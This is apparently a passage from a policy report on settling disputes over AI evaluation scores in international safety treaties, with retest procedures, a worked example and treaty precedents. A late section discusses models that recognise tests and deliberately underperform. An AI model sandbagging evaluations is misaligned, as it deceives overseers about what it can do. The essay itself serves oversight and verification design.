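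*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty in which test results would matter more. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause a model's development if the risk was unacceptable. Some tests require security clearances that an institute may have only for models from its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results, and a dispute over a score would begin when one of them refused.

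Other proposals name an institution but not a procedure. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese experts with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, recommends dispute resolution and arbitration modeled on the WTO. The recommendation is one row in a table, with no deadline and no indication of who would decide. OpenAI has backed a global AI body led by the United States and including China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

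In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention sets broad obligations and leaves the details to later protocols, so rules for disputes could come years after the convention. Scholefield and colleagues cite legal scholars who advise negotiators to specify the means of verification from the start.

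Some of these gaps are deliberate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the design of a verification body as mainly a political question and leaves it open. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says advocates of an international AI agency still have to work out what inspectors would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most useful guidance on doubtful evidence. They suggest that inspectors with ambiguous findings first ask for clarification, ideally through a standing consultative commission. Inspectors could then investigate the suspicious site or project more closely, and after that use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the developer switch off its computers during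 the investigation. Partial penalties could deter a country from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove.

### Which disputes to accept, and who decides them

A body that accepts every complaint will waste time on differences that change nothing. If a duty applies from 50 per cent and two teams report 70 and 78, the duty applies either way. An agreement could therefore let the body hear a dispute only if the gap between the scores exceeds the tolerance and someone's obligations depend on which score is right.

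The body also needs authority to settle disputes about methods and rules, because a government that loses a dispute over a measured result may challenge those next. If a government changes the subject of its complaint after every new result, that is a sign that this is happening.

A dispute could also start without a government having to accuse anyone of cheating. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, in which unusual patterns of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. For disputed evaluation scores, a gap larger than the tolerance could automatically trigger a retest.

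Past treaties suggest who would decide disputes. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 arrangements for checking compliance in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, an international body did the checking in 47 per cent of cases. International bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 checks that resulted from a challenge. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that governments want a neutral inspector when they suspect each other.

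An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore probably begin with two delegations. They could negotiate the rules, but someone else should establish the facts. One option is a panel of three experts who serve as individuals. Each government would choose one, and the third would be drawn by lot from an agreed list. If the two chosen experts always side with the governments that appointed them, the third is deciding every case alone, and the governments should change how they appoint experts.

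### Who repeats the test

The developer knows its model best but has an interest in the result. Its government's institute may have the necessary clearances, but it may also have produced one of the disputed scores. If the treaty's inspectorate produced the other score, it is in effect a party to the dispute too. The OPCW's approach, which suits this situation, would be to send the work to at least two laboratories that produced neither score and have passed regular proficiency tests.

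There may not be enough such laboratories yet. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants in a dialogue that summer generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes.

Blanks and controls would work for AI models too. Each laboratory would receive the disputed model, a blank (a weak model that should solve almost nothing) and a control (a model whose score the organisers already know), all under coded names. If a laboratory got the control's score wrong, its score for the disputed model would not be credible. The control should be an unreleased version, because testers might recognise a famous model by its style.

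Laboratories can also agree for a bad reason, such as sharing the same faulty software. If chance alone should make two runs differ by a couple of points, laboratories that match to a tenth of a point every time are probably not working independently.

A retest can consist of fresh runs, which show how much the score varies by chance, or an exact replay of a recorded run, which shows whether the sealed model gave the answers in the log. Baker and colleagues explain why exact replay is difficult. Models often choose words partly at random. Computers also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Some models process a question differently depending on which other questions arrive with it. Baker and colleagues expect that recording the random numbers, keeping questions in their original batches and using whole-number arithmetic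 would make exact replay feasible.

### Protecting the model, the logs and the tasks

Few developers would send a model's weights to a laboratory in a rival country. Testers could instead work on a small computing cluster that both sides guard, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. Before the retest, both sides would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it didn't match the fingerprint taken during the original test, the laboratories would know they had the wrong model.

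Very little information needs to leave the cluster. A pass or fail on each of 400 tasks takes 400 bits, or 50 bytes, so 20 runs take one kilobyte, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes. Baker and colleagues caution that even kilobytes could reveal an algorithm, so both sides would need to check the output before releasing it.

Software that could check a model without exposing its secrets would make this easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no such software is yet reliable enough for governments. For now, negotiators would have to rely on guards, locked rooms and supervised computers.

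Logs may contain personal data or dangerous instructions, so the parties could encrypt them, keep them in the developer's country and delete them when the case ends. The cost of storage is too small to justify keeping no logs. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model.

A developer needs to see the tasks to challenge its score, but it could then train its next model on them. The body could disclose only the disputed tasks and replace them afterwards with new ones of similar difficulty. If a later model does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, the old tasks have probably leaked.

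### Deadlines, and what the developer may do meanwhile

A dispute over a reading should take days, one over a method weeks, and one over a rule a month or two. Missing a deadline needs a consequence. For example, if the developer's government hands over its logs late, the inspectorate's score could count until they arrive, and if the inspectorate is late, the developer's score could count instead. A party that repeatedly claims a file is incomplete, restarting the clock each time, is using the procedure to delay.

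The most important consequence to settle is which score determines the model's status during the case. If the lower score counted, the developer would lose nothing by waiting, like the United States in the dispute over its submarine tubes, but it would want a quick answer if the higher one did.

While a score is disputed, it seems better to match the restriction to the duty that depends on the score than to stop all work on the model. Stopping all work would be the safest course, and the draft superintelligence treaty lets its technical body order a pause in training when monitoring reveals worrying abilities. But a pause can be expensive, and a rival could file a complaint to hold up a competitor. If the duty is an outside review before release, the review can start at once. The developer could keep training its working copy while a sealed copy stays available for the retest, but couldn't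 release a more capable version without review.

A developer might also release a successor and declare the dispute irrelevant, so a new version should not end the case. The ruling could apply to each successor until the developer shows that the successor's score is below the limit.

### Proof, votes and legal force

Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. Righetti also points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

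A dispute over a score allows a narrower rule. The complaining side would have to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance. The developer's government would then have to explain the gap, because it can get the model and the records. If it refused to provide them, the experts could draw an unfavourable conclusion, as WTO panels can. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Missing logs for exactly the tasks in dispute should count as a refusal.

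A retest shouldn't need a vote to approve it, though members could have a short time to stop one that was plainly frivolous. A vote can't do much in a body with only two members, which is another reason for an automatic trigger. The accused could block a retest that needed both members' approval, and the accuser could insist on one that only a joint vote could stop. In a larger body, a series of unexplained abstentions suggests that governments are protecting a friend.

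The score should be binding. Governments are more likely to accept this if the ruling settles only the number and the test setup, and leaves the question of how dangerous the model is to political debate. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, chemical weapons inspectors can ask whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. WTO arbitrators set the sum in the beef dispute without having to decide whether the hormones were dangerous.

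An advisory result would be easier to negotiate and might be enough for a first agreement, but governments could praise each report and keep using their own scores. A binding result needs penalties that fit the violation, such as more frequent inspections or a temporary loss of access to shared chips.

The losing government could also leave the agreement. START I, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI, let a party withdraw on six months' notice. The body should therefore settle disputes in well under six months, so that a government can't escape a ruling by giving notice when the case begins.

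Appeals should cover fairness and interpretation, not the measurements themselves. The ruling should stay in force during the appeal. Judges should remain in office until governments replace them, because otherwise one member could stop all appeals by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO. An unfilled seat is an early sign of such blocking.

### A case with scores of 46 and 54 per cent

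Suppose an agreement requires any model that scores 50 per cent or more on a set of 400 tasks to undergo outside review before release. The developer's government reports a score of 46 per cent (184 tasks), while the inspectorate reports 54 per cent (216 tasks).

If the two teams had drawn separate samples of tasks, the standard error of each score would be √(0.46 × 0.54 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or about 3.5 points, so the gap of 8 points is about 2.3 standard errors. That gap would trigger a retest if the tolerance were two standard errors (7 points) but not if it were four (14 points). With the wider tolerance, the parties would have to treat the two scores as equivalent even though only one of them triggers the duty. With the narrower one, honest teams would have an unnecessary retest about 1 time in 22, compared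 with about 1 in 16,000 with the wider one. Since a retest is less trouble than a diplomatic crisis, the narrower tolerance seems better.

Both teams used the same 400 tasks, so neither had an easier set, and only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Suppose the model solved 56 tasks only in the inspectorate's run and 24 only in the government's. The net difference of 32 tasks is the 8-point gap. If the differences were due to chance alone, each of those 80 tasks would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the net difference would have a standard error of √80, or about 9 tasks. The gap is then 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.3.

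The same two scores can give quite different answers:

| Solved only in the inspectorate's run | Solved only in the government's run | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | 84 | 2.3 |
| 56 | 24 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 8 | 4.6 |

Even a tolerance of four standard errors would trigger a retest if the runs differed on fewer than 64 tasks. Both sides should therefore have to submit results for each task as well as the total.

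The burden of proof could decide this case without a retest. Suppose the party with the burden has to show, with 95 per cent confidence, which side of 50 per cent the model would fall on if it faced many more tasks of the same kind. By the usual approximation, the government would need a score of 183 tasks or fewer, and it has 184. The inspectorate would need 217 or more, and it has 216. Each misses by one task, so whichever party has the burden loses. Averaging the two scores wouldn't avoid the problem, because the average is exactly 50 per cent, where the duty begins.

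If the laboratories retest by running each setup ten times, the standard error of the difference in the middle row of the table falls from about 2.2 points to 0.7. A gap caused by luck would probably shrink to a point or two. If the averages are still 8 points apart, the gap is more than 11 standard errors, and chance is no longer a credible explanation. The tasks are the same, and the fingerprint shows that the model is too, so the cause is almost certainly the test setup or the marking.

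The laboratories should then swap setups. If the government's setup gives about 46 per cent in both laboratories and the inspectorate's gives about 54, the setups cause the difference. The laboratories could then change one element at a time, and might find that the government allowed the model 30 minutes per task while the inspectorate allowed two hours. If each laboratory instead gets its original score with either setup, the cause is something nobody wrote down, perhaps the hardware or how staff mark answers.

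If the agreement specifies a time limit, that finding ends the dispute. Otherwise, the parties now have a rule dispute, which more runs won't settle.

### The same case under the four procedures

Suppose the inspectorate reports its score on 1 March 2027 and another government demands action at noon that day.

Under New START's rules, that government could request an extra session of the commission. The delegations might meet in mid-April, run the two setups together and sign an agreement on the time limit. If they failed to agree, the next regular session might not be until the autumn, and the developer's government could go on reporting 46 per cent into 2028.

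At the OPCW, a government that sent a question through the Council would get an answer by 13 March. If it demanded a challenge inspection instead, members would have until midnight on 1 March to stop the inspection. Inspectors who landed at noon on 3 March would get inside by the end of 7 March and leave by noon on 11 March. They would probably have time to repeat a 400-task test if the site had spare computing capacity. The host would receive a draft report by 31 March, and the Council, which is made up of governments, would then decide what the result meant.

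The test-ban treaty's procedure would require an explanation by the evening of 4 March and a vote by noon on 5 March. If 30 governments voted for an inspection, inspectors would arrive by 7 March, send a progress report by 30 March and finish by 4 May, or by 13 July with the longest extension. But they might not vote for one over a gap of 8 points, and then the lower score would stand after four days without anyone having repeated the test.

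A WTO case would start with talks lasting until 30 April. If members created a panel at the end of June, its report would be due by the end of March 2028. If the panel took as long as those in the six scientific cases, the report would appear between July 2028 and October 2030. The loser might then have another 15 months to comply. The developer would probably have retired the model by then, but the panel would at least have explained whether 30 minutes or two hours was the right limit.

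A combined procedure could take the quickest useful part of each:

| Date in 2027 | Step | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The gap exceeds the tolerance, so a retest begins automatically. The developer seals a copy of the model, and the higher score counts for now. | START I's automatic third count |
| 6 March | The government explains its score, and both sides hand over their setups and their results for each task. | The draft superintelligence treaty's five-day limit |
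| 22 March | Two outside laboratories report on the repeated and swapped runs. | The OPCW's designated laboratories |
| 12 April | If the gap remains, this is the deadline for the two delegations to agree on which setup counts. | New START's commission |
| 12 May | If they can't agree, three experts rule on the setup and the score. | WTO panels |
| 19 May | The ruling takes effect unless three quarters of the members vote to stop it. | The OPCW's vote on challenge inspections |
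| 18 June | Any appeal ends. The ruling applies in the meantime. | WTO appeals before 2019 |

The case would take 79 days, or 109 with an appeal. These dates are illustrative, and the two weeks for the laboratories are the least certain. If the retest brought the scores within the tolerance, the dispute would end on 22 March, with the average of all the runs as the final score.

In this example, the experts would probably choose the two-hour limit, because the duty concerns what the model can do when other people use it, and those users don't have to stop after half an hour. The developer would then need an outside review, which would already have begun in March.

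### Objections to using these procedures for AI

None of these bodies has worked as fast as AI models change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The cycles may be even shorter, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A ruling after 79 days could concern a model that the developer has already replaced.

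But a ruling on the test setup still applies when a new model replaces the old one. Once the experts have decided that two hours is the right limit, the next model gets two hours too, and the delegations can't reopen the argument. The tasks will still become too easy, so the delegations will have to replace them regularly. New START's commission made technical changes of this kind without amending the treaty, though much less often than AI would require.

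A harder objection to answer is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Deliberate underperformance can only lower a score, so the higher of two scores is usually better evidence of what a model can do, unless the model has seen the tasks before or found a way to cheat. In the example, the government's score would deserve more suspicion than the inspectorate's. Laboratories can also make some tests look like ordinary work and compare the results.

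Comparing two teams' scores won't reveal that a model is underperforming if it does so for both, because they will report the same low score and no dispute will arise. Looking inside the model might one day reveal abilities it didn't show in testing, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), such methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A body that compares scores therefore can't replace research on how to detect underperformance.

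Few qualified people are independent of the AI companies. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their tenure to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same pay and tenure limit would lose the people it trained to the companies it inspects.

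Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, less than a quarter of the CTBTO's budget. Governments can afford that, though they may dislike paying officials so much. Many disputes would also be about statistics, software or marking, which people outside the leading companies understand well. The WTO's rule that strong opinions alone don't disqualify an expert would help too. But a former OpenAI engineer could judge a dispute over a Chinese company's model only if China accepted that a former employee of a competitor was independent, which it might well not.

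Finally, good procedures may fail when relations between governments are bad. Lawfare argued that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" have to account for the difficulties the IAEA and the OPCW have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. A government determined to hide a model can refuse to seal a copy, just as Russia refused to meet in the New START commission. The combined procedure can't prevent a refusal, but it penalizes one, because the higher score remains in effect until the government cooperates.
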